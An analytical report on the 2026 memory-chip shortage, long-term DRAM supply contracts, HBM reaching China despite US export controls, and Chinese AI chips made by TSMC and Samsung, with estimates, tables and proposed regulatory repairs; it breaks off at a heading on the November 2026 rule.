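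Demand from AI data centres rose faster than memory makers could add capacity. HBM makes the shortage worse because it needs more wafers than traditional DRAM, according to SK Hynix's prospectus. A maker that moves wafers to HBM therefore loses more ordinary memory than it gains in HBM.

Samsung's memory lines ran for 100% of their available time from January to September 2026, and its average memory price was about 270% above the 2025 average. Choi Jeong-gu, an analyst at Counterpoint, said buyers had begun to care more about securing supply than negotiating price. The flash market was also tight. Makers shipped 6% more bits in the third quarter than in the second, while the price per bit rose about 16%, according to 권.

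SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. 鲍 (2026) reported in *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期* that Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027. Both companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts, because customers who fear a long shortage will sign long contracts. SK Hynix is more cautious in its prospectus, where it warns that some customers may be ordering ahead of their needs, in which case orders overstate true demand.

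Price increases are showing early signs of slowing. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, less than in the third, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. One reason is that PC and smartphone makers can hardly afford further increases.

### How long-term agreements divide the output

A long-term agreement commits a memory maker to supply a customer for several years. These contracts spread quickly in 2026. In the middle of the year, according to its prospectus, SK Hynix still typically agreed quantities and prices with customers at the time of purchase. By late October, it had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, saw this as a possible break from the industry's usual pattern of boom and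 bust.

SK Hynix's agreements normally run for five years, and the company is discussing longer terms with some customers, according to *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). Three to five years is usual across the industry.

SK Hynix and its customers agree on a price range, within which the price moves with the market. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings from long-term agreements apply to about half of all DRAM purchases. A Chinese cloud company without such an agreement has to buy DRAM with no price ceiling.

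Micron has disclosed the most about customer prepayments. 龙 reported that it has signed 26 of what it calls strategic customer agreements. Customers have made financial commitments worth $32 billion under these agreements, mostly as cash prepayments. Micron expects the agreements to cover more than 35% of its revenue by 2030.

SK Hynix has committed more than 50% of its capacity for each of 2027 and 2028. Kim Dong-won of the Korean brokerage KB Securities estimates that Samsung has committed about 80% of its planned 2027 output. If SK Hynix had committed exactly half, the two companies' combined share, weighted by DRAM revenue, would be about 67%, close to the industry estimate of 70 to 80%.

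No maker has published a separate share for American buyers. People in the industry say Samsung's first five contract customers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, all American. Samsung was negotiating with five more large customers in October, and SK Hynix has said only that its 14 contract customers include global cloud companies. American buyers probably hold most of the committed output, but the 70 to 80% figure covers all customers with agreements.

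### The reported requests for ten-year contracts

The South Korean newspaper Maeil Business reported on 27 October 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term agreements. The requests covered LPDDR as well as DDR memory, and some ran for ten years, to 2035.

Other outlets soon repeated the story without adding independent evidence. In *Speicherpreise*, on the German technology site ComputerBase, Hüber named Maeil Business as the source and noted that nobody had confirmed the agreements. Three days after the first report, Wang (2026) still described the agreements as requests in *Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance reportedly seek 10-year DRAM deals*.

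The best support is SK Hynix's statement on 28 October that it was discussing terms of more than five years with some customers. It did not name them, and they could be American. In its November quarterly report, Samsung mentioned multi-year memory contracts with several global customers, also without naming them. No report up to early December appears to have confirmed a signed ten-year contract with any of the three Chinese companies.

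The requests are still plausible. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September that China had more than 24 gigawatts of AI data centres, compared with 56 in the United States, and that China had about 20 more under construction or planned. The owners of the Chinese data centres will need memory for years. Because their American competitors signed contracts first, the Chinese buyers may be offering ten-year terms to secure supply.

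### The makers' incentives and risks

SK Hynix hardly needs Chinese customers to keep its factories busy in 2026. Its operating profit was 80% of revenue in the third quarter, and it could probably sell the same memory elsewhere. Whether a Chinese contract is worthwhile for the company depends on what happens when the memory shortage ends.

The memory industry has often built too many factories at the top of the market. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner* warned that memory makers would probably lose pricing power and that the industry could enter a downturn. Samsung alone planned to invest about 77 trillion won in its chip business in 2026. A contract to 2035 would guarantee sales for five years after 2030, when SK Hynix forecasts that the shortage will end.

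Chinese buyers would also make the Korean companies less dependent on a few American customers. SK Hynix's two largest customers accounted for 27% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and its US subsidiaries accounted for nearly two-thirds. If American cloud companies cut their investment in AI, Chinese companies might not cut theirs at the same time.

Refusing to sell would also help China's own memory makers. CXMT's third-quarter revenue rose more than sevenfold from a year earlier, to 118.7 billion yuan, with a gross margin of almost 90%, so it has plenty of money to expand. It already has a supply deal with Tencent. Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, pointed out that the growth of CXMT and the flash maker YMTC could weaken the bargaining power of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A Korean maker that signs a ten-year supply contract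 with Alibaba keeps some of Alibaba's demand away from CXMT.

The main risk in such a contract is a change in US law. SK Hynix stopped selling to Huawei in September 2020, after BIS tightened its rules on foreign-made goods, and warns in its prospectus that it could lose other key customers in the same way. A contract to 2035 would run through two more US presidential elections. If the US banned the sales halfway through, the maker would have to find new buyers, perhaps during a glut, and might have to return any prepayment.

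The buyer could also break the contract. If market prices fell well below the agreed range, a Chinese cloud company would have a strong reason to demand new terms or stop buying, and a Korean company might struggle to enforce the contract in China. A large prepayment reduces this risk because the buyer could lose the money, but it also increases what the memory maker may owe if a ban ends the sales.

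Even without a ban, memory makers have to consider how US officials would view a Chinese contract during a shortage. SK Hynix's prospectus says that customers may complain to politicians and regulators about how memory makers allocate scarce supply, and that some already have. In June 2026, buyers of products containing ordinary DRAM filed an antitrust suit in California.

### Whether the sales displace American buyers

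While production lines are full, every memory module sold to a Chinese company such as Alibaba leaves less for other buyers, but this does not necessarily mean that an American company such as Amazon will be short of memory.

SK Hynix's revenue does not establish displacement. Between 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share from its Chinese subsidiaries rose by 4.6 percentage points and the share from its US subsidiaries fell by 4.1, but price changes could have caused this even if the proportion of memory shipped to each country stayed the same. American customers buy large amounts of HBM, which SK Hynix cannot normally sell to Chinese companies. Ordinary DRAM has risen in price much faster than HBM, so a country that buys only ordinary DRAM will account for more of the revenue even if it receives no more memory. The US subsidiaries' revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was also about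 twice their quarterly average for 2025.

Orders in the third quarter are better evidence, and they suggest the opposite. TrendForce found that North American cloud companies ordered extra server modules after negotiating their long-term agreements. SK Hynix raised its average price more than Samsung or Micron, mainly because these customers paid much more. Chinese demand may have helped raise prices, but American cloud companies were still able to increase their orders.

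Buyers with less money to spend are more likely to lose out. Samsung has directed its limited capacity towards AI products, and makers of phones and PCs now compete with data centres for LPDDR. The Korean brokerage Daishin Securities expects server makers to pay almost as much for LPDDR as for standard server memory. Many of the phone makers that cannot match such prices are Chinese.

With one CPU for every two accelerators, as in the second row of the cluster table, a million accelerators would need 750,000 terabytes of DRAM, or about 1.4% of annual world shipments at the third-quarter rate. Chinese cloud companies need more than this for their other servers, but their AI clusters alone do not use enough memory to explain the shortage.

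A ban on these sales would free less memory for American companies than the Korean makers now send to China. Chinese cloud companies would turn to CXMT and outbid some of its current customers, such as phone makers, who would then try to buy from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. American companies would gain the most if CXMT could not expand quickly and its other customers bought less memory overall.

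Sales to Chinese firms could most plausibly displace sales to American ones in the part of 2027 output that the makers have not yet promised to anyone. Kim estimates that this part is about 20% of Samsung's production, and large cloud companies are still competing for it. If Samsung sold much of it to Alibaba or Tencent under a ten-year contract, American companies that wanted more memory than they had reserved would have less to bid for, and the loss could continue long after 2027.

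## High-bandwidth memory reaching China despite the ban

Most of the Korean HBM in Chinese AI accelerators probably entered China before the US ban took effect. An unknown amount has arrived since, packaged with processors too weak to need a licence. In November 2026, a broker in Shenzhen put the price of one HBM3E stack at about $4,000, perhaps ten times what an ordinary customer pays.

### The stockpile

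Chinese buyers had plenty of warning, because US officials had signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming (Grunewald and Akula, 2026, *High-Bandwidth Memory*). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it (BIS, 2024).

Samsung had a strong reason to sell in those four weeks. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung had failed to break into the supply chain for Western accelerators and sold its HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. Samsung needed a US licence to sell HBM directly to Huawei, which was on the Entity List. Before the deadline, it generally needed no licence to sell to another Chinese company, unless it knew that Huawei would get the memory.

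SemiAnalysis had published a first estimate of the stockpile five months earlier, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The table compares the published figures.

| Estimate | Total stacks | From Samsung | Sold in the four weeks before the deadline | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 million | Largest supplier, no figure | No figure | Huawei |
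| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 13 million | 11.4 million | 7 million | Chinese companies in general |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | 13 million | 13 million | 7 million | Huawei, Baidu and others |

All three sources give a total of 13 million stacks, but they are probably not independent. Grunewald and Akula count 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after it, which matches SemiAnalysis's total, and they repeat its estimate that the stockpile would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. SemiAnalysis works from company reports and its own supply-chain data, so its total is an analyst's estimate, not an official count. The sources differ on how much came from Samsung and how much of the stock belongs to Huawei.

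The figure of 7 million is the least certain, because the September article places these sales in the month between the announcement and the deadline but also says Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". If the figure is right for the month, more than half of the stockpile reached China after BIS announced the ban.

TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910C and found HBM2E from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. A teardown cannot show how many stacks Huawei bought or when.

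### How much is left

Nobody has published a count of the remaining stacks, but Huawei's production gives a rough idea. An Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and the simpler 910B has one die and four stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If all the 2024 accelerators were 910Bs, the memory in them comes to:

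2024: 507,000 × 4 = 2.0 million stacks

2025: (653,000 × 8) + (152,000 × 4) = 5.8 million stacks

That would leave about 5 million of the 13 million stacks, although Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Packaging losses could explain the difference. Grunewald and Akula assume that only seven in ten packaged accelerators work. If Huawei lost the memory in the other three, it would have used about 11 million stacks by the end of 2025 and had fewer than 2 million left. With the same losses, the whole stockpile would be enough for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs instead of 1.6 million.

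Other production figures suggest that more memory stacks were left. Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026, according to Particle.news's summary of Bloomberg reporting. That implies output of only about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure. Huawei would then have started 2026 with 6 to 8 million stacks, depending on packaging losses, minus whatever Baidu and other designers had taken. The planned 600,000 accelerators alone would need 4.8 million stacks.

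By November 2026, Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and it had asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, as summarised by Stan (2026) in *HBM smuggling*. The request suggests that Huawei was short of the memory it wanted.

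Huawei may still have older memory, however. The 910C uses HBM2E, which is two generations behind the HBM3E that Chinese buyers are now paying $4,000 for, so a shortage of HBM3E is weak evidence that the HBM2E has run out. Chinese factories also make some HBM, and estimates for 2026 range from 2 million to 7 million stacks.

### Why a weak processor creates a gap

When HBM shares a package with a processor, BIS normally looks only at the package's total processing performance (TPP).

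Suppose a design firm outside China buys an HBM3E stack and has it packaged with a processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The processor's TPP is 10 × 8 = 80. The limits on data-centre processors start at 1,600, so the package's performance doesn't trigger a licence requirement for China, even if it contains several of the fastest stacks. A Chinese buyer who wants only the memory can discard the processor.

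The legality of such shipments is doubtful, although SemiAnalysis called them "technically allowed". Under the December 2024 rule, BIS judges a package by its processor only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", as TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out. If nobody wants the processor, processing is hardly the package's main function, so BIS could argue that the package is still controlled HBM. The exporter could reply that processing is all the processor was designed to do.

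A memory maker still needs a licence if it has reason to know that the design firm is buying for a Chinese company. Once someone in China removes the stack from the package, it is loose HBM again. The licence requirement also covers transfers within China, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A broker who sells the recovered memory in Shenzhen is therefore probably breaking US law, but American officials are unlikely to detect the sale.

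A deliberate scheme to supply Huawei would thus break the rules at more than one point. The gap makes such a scheme hard to detect, because each company involved may see only ordinary business. The memory maker has an order from a foreign chip designer, the packaging company has a customer with a modest product, and a customs officer sees a processor well below the US limits.

### The Faraday case

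In April 2025, SemiAnalysis described the first known case, reporting that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others. Faraday had SPIL, a packaging company, combine the memory with a cheap 16 nm logic die, and then shipped the packages to China. According to Grunewald and Akula, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used this method in late 2024 and early 2025.

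Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover HBM from such a package, according to TechRadar.

SemiAnalysis based its case partly on CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply in early 2025, just after the controls took effect. This supports the allegation, but revenue cannot show how many stacks reached China or who ended up with them. By September revenue had returned to normal, and SemiAnalysis concluded that the shipments had stopped. It partly credited its own reporting, which had begun with a private disclosure in January.

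Grunewald and Akula repeated that judgement in February 2026 but thought others would probably try the same thing. Revenue figures can reveal the trade only at companies that publish them, so a small private design firm could take it over without appearing in stock-exchange filings.

### The November 2026 report

On 2 November 2026, The Information described a trade that brings high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China despite the ban. One of its sources runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres but give the firm a reason to order HBM. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia package the processors with the memory, and the packages go to China through Hong Kong. The memory is mostly sold to Huawei's customers, according to *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the report.

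A smuggler who orders memory in South Korea said that several others now use the same route. The smuggler expects Korean and American enforcement to tighten and plans to sell most of the company next year. If others are using the route, the trade has grown since the Faraday case, but the planned sale gives the smuggler a reason to exaggerate how much business there is.

The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people who know Huawei's supply chain. Its account of what Huawei told customers fits the shortage that SemiAnalysis had predicted. But as TechRadar noted, the report gives no shipment volumes, cites no seizures and names no companies, and The Information said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. No public source documents how many stacks have reached China since the ban.

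### What the ban costs a Chinese buyer

The Shenzhen broker said that an HBM3E stack now cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Memory makers do not publish their contract prices, but HBM sells at close to the price of ordinary DRAM, which averaged $15.20 per gigabyte in the third quarter. At that price, an HBM3E stack, which usually holds 24 or 36 gigabytes, would cost roughly $365 or $550.

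| Price basis | One stack | Accelerator with eight stacks | 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated contract price, 24 GB stack | $365 | $2,900 | $29 million |
| Estimated contract price, 36 GB stack | $547 | $4,400 | $44 million |
| Broker's price in China | $4,000 | $32,000 | $320 million |

By this estimate, the Chinese buyer pays 7 to 11 times the contract price, or about $28,000 more for the memory in each accelerator than a customer who can buy directly. For a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the extra cost is around $280 million, more than the cluster's ordinary DRAM would cost even with one CPU per accelerator. The true cost is probably higher, since TechRadar cites a Korean newspaper's report that many stacks do not survive removal, and a black-market buyer is unlikely to get a warranty.

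The worldwide memory shortage explains only a small part of the increase. Samsung and SK Hynix raised their HBM3E prices by nearly 20% for 2026, according to DIGITIMES, while the broker's price rose about tenfold. If the broker remembers correctly, smuggled HBM3E cost little more than legal HBM3E in late 2025. The ban seems to have become expensive for Chinese buyers only during 2026, as the stockpile shrank and Huawei prepared an accelerator that needed newer memory.

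The price of smuggled HBM rose even though more smugglers entered the business, so supply probably remains far below demand. This inference depends on one broker's figures for two dates, and supply could have increased considerably if demand also rose.

The profit is large enough to keep smugglers interested even if they ruin much of what they buy. If they lost half the stacks, each one they sold would still have cost them only about $730 to $1,100 in memory at contract prices, not counting packaging, processors and transport.

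The memory makers could easily overlook diversion on a scale that matters to China. Bernstein's estimates put the combined HBM revenue of Samsung and SK Hynix at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $15.20 per gigabyte, that revenue would come from 30 to 45 million stacks. A million diverted stacks would be only 2 to 3% of one quarter's sales but could supply 125,000 accelerators before packaging losses.

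### Responses and prosecutions

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. These statements could be true even if Huawei's accelerators contain the companies' memory, because a distributor or a design firm may have diverted it after an ordinary sale. The companies could still face US scrutiny, as TSMC did in 2024 after its logic dies turned up in Huawei products.

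BIS does not appear to have commented publicly on the November report. Two weeks later it filed a rule that may make part of the trade harder, although it covers logic dies, not memory. BIS presumes that logic dies made on processes of 16/14 nm or below are for controlled AI chips. Until November, a small designer without US approval could overcome the presumption if the foundry checked the chip itself or if one of 24 approved packaging companies confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to 이. Designers that are based in China, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or have a parent company there, can no longer use either option. The change would affect a front company in Malaysia, but not one in South Korea or Taiwan unless its parent was in one of the listed countries.

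No authority appears to have announced a prosecution for diverting HBM, but South Korea and Taiwan have brought related charges. South Korea's customs office uncovered a company that had sent 53,000 American-made chips worth $11.6 million to China between 2020 and 2023, and prosecutors charged all its executives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul indicted ten people for leaking memory technology to the Chinese maker CXMT, as Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) reported. That case concerned know-how, including some for HBM, rather than finished stacks. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over exports of AI servers to China, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*.

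The Korean customs case was easier to prove than an HBM case would be, because the smugglers had not declared the chips. If an exporter truthfully declared a package as a processor, prosecutors would need to show what the exporter knew about its real purpose.

### Proposed repairs

Grunewald and Akula want BIS to publish warning signs that would help chipmakers and packaging companies recognise suspicious orders, and to investigate whether Taiwanese or Korean companies knowingly supplied HBM for removal in China. The warning signs would make it harder for a company to claim ignorance later. Honest packagers would have a modest amount of extra work, mainly asking customers more questions, but they might turn away small designers with unusual products to be safe.

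BIS could also clarify when processing is a package's dominant function. A test of whether the memory is worth more than the processor could catch genuine AI accelerators. HBM already accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula, so a small rise in memory prices could change a product's legal classification.

A limit on the memory bandwidth of the whole package would be easier to apply. BIS already uses such a measure, "total DRAM bandwidth", in its January 2026 policy, but its ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second is too high for this purpose. An HBM3E stack supplies up to about 1,230 gigabytes per second, so a package with five stacks would still be under the limit.

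A ratio of bandwidth to processing power would separate the products better:

ratio = memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ TPP

Nvidia's H200 has a ratio of about 0.3, and the memory-heavy H20 about 1.7. The package in the earlier example, with one HBM3E stack and a TPP of 80, has a ratio of 15. With a limit of 5, for example, the package would need a licence, while both Nvidia chips would remain under the existing rules. Smugglers could respond by using more powerful processors, but these would cost more and could come closer to the existing limits. The limit would also apply to some legitimate products, such as programmable chips for network equipment, which combine HBM with little of the processing power that TPP measures. Their makers would need an exception or a licence for each Chinese customer.

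Another option is to count the stacks, as BIS already requires in some cases under License Exception HBM. BIS could extend the requirement to HBM packaged in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. But a packager can account for every stack without knowing whether a later buyer will remove them. To detect removal, the records would have to follow the finished packages to their users, and packaging companies would have to ask their customers for sales information that many regard as confidential.

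BIS's foundry rules are already stricter for packages with HBM. Its January 2025 rule raises the transistor limit for unapproved designers to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for packages without HBM, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The limit stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM, so a very weak processor can still be packaged with it. Further restrictions of this kind would mainly affect small designers and the companies that package their chips. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, Nepes and SFA Semicon, according to 이.

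Better enforcement would burden legitimate packagers less than a broader rule. Grunewald and Akula support the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 bill that would pay whistleblowers out of the penalties for export violations. Rewards might work well against this trade because, according to one smuggler, more and more people know the route. Grunewald and Akula also support raising BIS's budget by 60%, to $303 million.

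Grunewald and Akula recommend announcing future controls with as little notice as possible to prevent another stockpile, even if allied governments have less time to agree. BIS came close to this in November 2026, when its rule took effect three days after filing. According to Morrison Foerster, companies got a conditional 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way. Such an exception protects packagers with goods in transit without giving Chinese buyers a month to place new orders.

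## Chinese-designed AI chips made by TSMC and Samsung

A Chinese company that designs AI accelerators can order the logic die from a domestic foundry or from TSMC or Samsung. Until November 2026, it could have a modest die made abroad on an advanced process without a US licence. BIS ended this on 19 November, and both foundries paused some shipments to China. American officials had distrusted such orders since 2024, when dies TSMC had made for a little-known Chinese designer were found in Huawei's accelerators.

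### Why Chinese designers use foreign foundries

Most leading AI chips are made on processes of 7 nm or below, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China's SMIC offers a comparable process but lacks ASML's most advanced machines, and other chip designers have to compete with Huawei for its capacity.

A more experienced foundry also delivers more working dies per wafer. Defects land on the wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple estimate of the working share is:

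yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

A standard wafer has room for about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres, a typical size for a large AI chip. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 55% of the dies work, or 49 per wafer. With 0.3 defects, only 17% work, or 15 per wafer. These defect rates are illustrative, but they show how a less practised foundry could need three times as many wafers to make the same number of accelerators.

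Samsung has made AI chips for Baidu since the first Kunlun processor, a 14 nm design that went into production in 2020. Reuters reported in 2024 that TSMC's customers included MetaX and Enflame, two Shanghai companies that had submitted designs for less powerful chips to stay within US limits. Such orders were legal as long as the finished chip stayed below the limits and the buyer was not on a US blacklist.

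### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, through the same rule change that ended SK Hynix's sales to Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency mining machine maker Bitmain, was not on the Entity List at the time and could still place orders with TSMC.

In the autumn of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. Two people familiar with the US investigation said the die matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025). After the teardown, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal (2025). The public case against Sophgo rests largely on this match, because a teardown can identify who made a die but not how it reached Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei,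 and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

The US government responded within weeks. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The US blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. At a Senate hearing in February, Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to oversee export controls, called the reports "a huge concern".

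Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design. SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained "millions" through Sophgo, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department has published a count.

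The estimate of 2.9 million dies is consistent with what SemiAnalysis published about Huawei's memory. At four HBM stacks per die, they would need 11.6 million of the estimated 13 million stacks in China's stockpile. Both figures come from the same analysts, so their agreement is weaker support than a match between independent estimates would be.

The dies were worth a great deal to Huawei. By SemiAnalysis's production figures, its accelerators for 2024 and 2025 required about:

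507,000 + (653,000 × 2) + 152,000 = 1.97 million dies

Packaging losses would raise the number, perhaps to 2.8 million if 30% of accelerators failed. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, but the TSMC dies alone could have covered the full two years.

### The possible penalty

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. Cao (2025) wrote in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how and when that would happen. No settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

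US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the illegal shipments, so a penalty of $1 billion implies dies worth at least $500 million. For 2.9 million dies, that comes to about $170 each, a plausible price for a large 7 nm die. In three other cases, BIS settled for very different shares of the shipments' value:

| Company and year of settlement | Goods and recipient | Value of shipments | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value | Same share of $500 million |
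|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives, Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | $136 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking tools, SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and similar devices, Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | $249 million |

The Seagate figures come from Claims Journal. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that the toolmaker paid the legal maximum, and BIS (2026) announced the Bosch settlement in June. Judging by these cases, TSMC might pay far less than $1 billion. By TrendForce's figures, even $1 billion would be under 3% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

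TSMC's best defence is probably that Sophgo deceived it. The special rule for Huawei covers foreign-made goods only if the seller knows that Huawei is involved, although "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that this is highly probable. The defence is weaker if the dies were powerful enough to fall under paragraph 3A090.a, as Moolenaar maintains, because TSMC would then have needed a licence to ship them to any company in China.

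### Why BIS stopped relying on designers' word

Before 2025, a foundry mostly had to judge a chip by what the customer told it. BIS had warned in October 2023 that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence. But a foundry that ships bare dies may never learn whether someone adds HBM. In the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, BIS (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

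BIS gave other reasons why foundries could not be expected to detect a false description. A customer can order dies just below the warning level and have another company combine several in one package. Contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and even an engineer who reads it may struggle to work out the chip's performance.

BIS therefore chose two properties that the manufacturers can check. The foundry knows which process it used, and together with the packaging company it can determine how many transistors the chip has. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies (OSATs) have had to presume that every logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a unless one of three conditions applies.

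**Approved or authorized designer.** BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Tesla. A designer headquartered in Taiwan or a close partner country listed by BIS can also be "authorized" if neither it nor any parent company is located in China or another arms-embargoed country. The foundry must vet each authorized designer and send BIS quarterly reports on the products and quantities the designer buys. Warning signs on the vetting form include a freight forwarder as the final destination and a customer who seems to be overpaying.

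If the foundry itself packages the chip outside China and the other embargoed countries, it can confirm that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.

One of 24 approved packaging companies (OSATs) can confirm the same thing. Under both checks, the limits are higher from 2027 for packages without HBM.

BIS intended authorized status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on that day can remain authorized until late June 2027.

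### What the transistor limit allows

BIS does not require anyone to count transistors individually. The packager adds up an estimate for each die:

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre that the process allows × die area

The limit therefore works as a limit on area, and it becomes stricter as the process improves. The table uses approximate public densities for TSMC's processes.

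| Process | Transistors per mm² | Largest total die area below 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 million | 1,034 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 million | 330 mm² |
| 5 nm | 138 million | 217 mm² |
| 3 nm | 215 million | 140 mm² |

Lithography machines cannot normally print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so a single 16 nm die always passes. Sophgo's order would have failed, because a 7 nm die of more than 600 square millimetres, about the size of the Ascend 910B's, has at least 55 billion transistors by this formula.

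Suppose a Shanghai company that is not on a US blacklist designs a small accelerator for running AI models and wants TSMC to make it at 7 nm. The chip has a 300-square-millimetre die, no HBM and a TPP of 1,500, just below the lower US limit of 1,600.

The designer cannot become approved or authorized because it is a Chinese company. But the die has about 27 billion transistors, so until November 2026 either TSMC or ASE could package the chip in Taiwan and clear it. The table compares this chip with some variations.

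| Version of the chip | Transistors | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai designer, packaged by TSMC in Taiwan | 27 billion | Cleared by TSMC | Licence needed |
| Shanghai designer, packaged by ASE in Taiwan | 27 billion | Cleared by ASE | Licence needed |
| Shanghai designer, packaged by a Chinese OSAT | 27 billion | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Shanghai designer, two dies in one package | 55 billion | Licence needed | Licence needed |
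| Singapore designer without a Chinese parent | 27 billion | Cleared by TSMC or ASE | Licence needed unless BIS approves the designer |
| Seoul designer without a Chinese parent | 27 billion | Cleared by authorized status or either check | No change |

A successful check only removes the presumption. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 would still need a licence for China, whatever its transistor count. But the packaging company confirms only the transistor count, so a designer who lied about performance might get the chip past the controls.

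### How a chip can pass the count and still be powerful

Transistor counts are a poor guide to AI performance because designers use transistors for different things. A phone processor has circuits for graphics, photography and radio signals, while an AI chip can devote most of its area to multiplication.

The first AI chip from the American company Groq is an extreme case, because it would pass the transistor check even though its TPP is above the limit of 4,800. Groq reported in 2020 that the chip, made at 14 nm, has 26.8 billion transistors and performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 750 × 8 = 6,000. Baidu's first Kunlun, also made at 14 nm, reached 260 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 2,080.

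These examples support the decision to include processes as old as 16/14 nm. They also show that a Chinese designer could have copied Groq's approach and obtained a strong chip by reporting its transistor count truthfully and misreporting its performance. No public evidence suggests that any did.

Buyers can also combine chips that comply with the limits. Three chips with a TPP just under 1,600 have nearly the calculating power of one at the 4,800 limit. However, the buyer pays for more packages and loses time moving data between them. Without HBM, each chip also generates text slowly. The arrangement could still be useful for smaller models or many separate requests.

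### The rule of 19 November 2026

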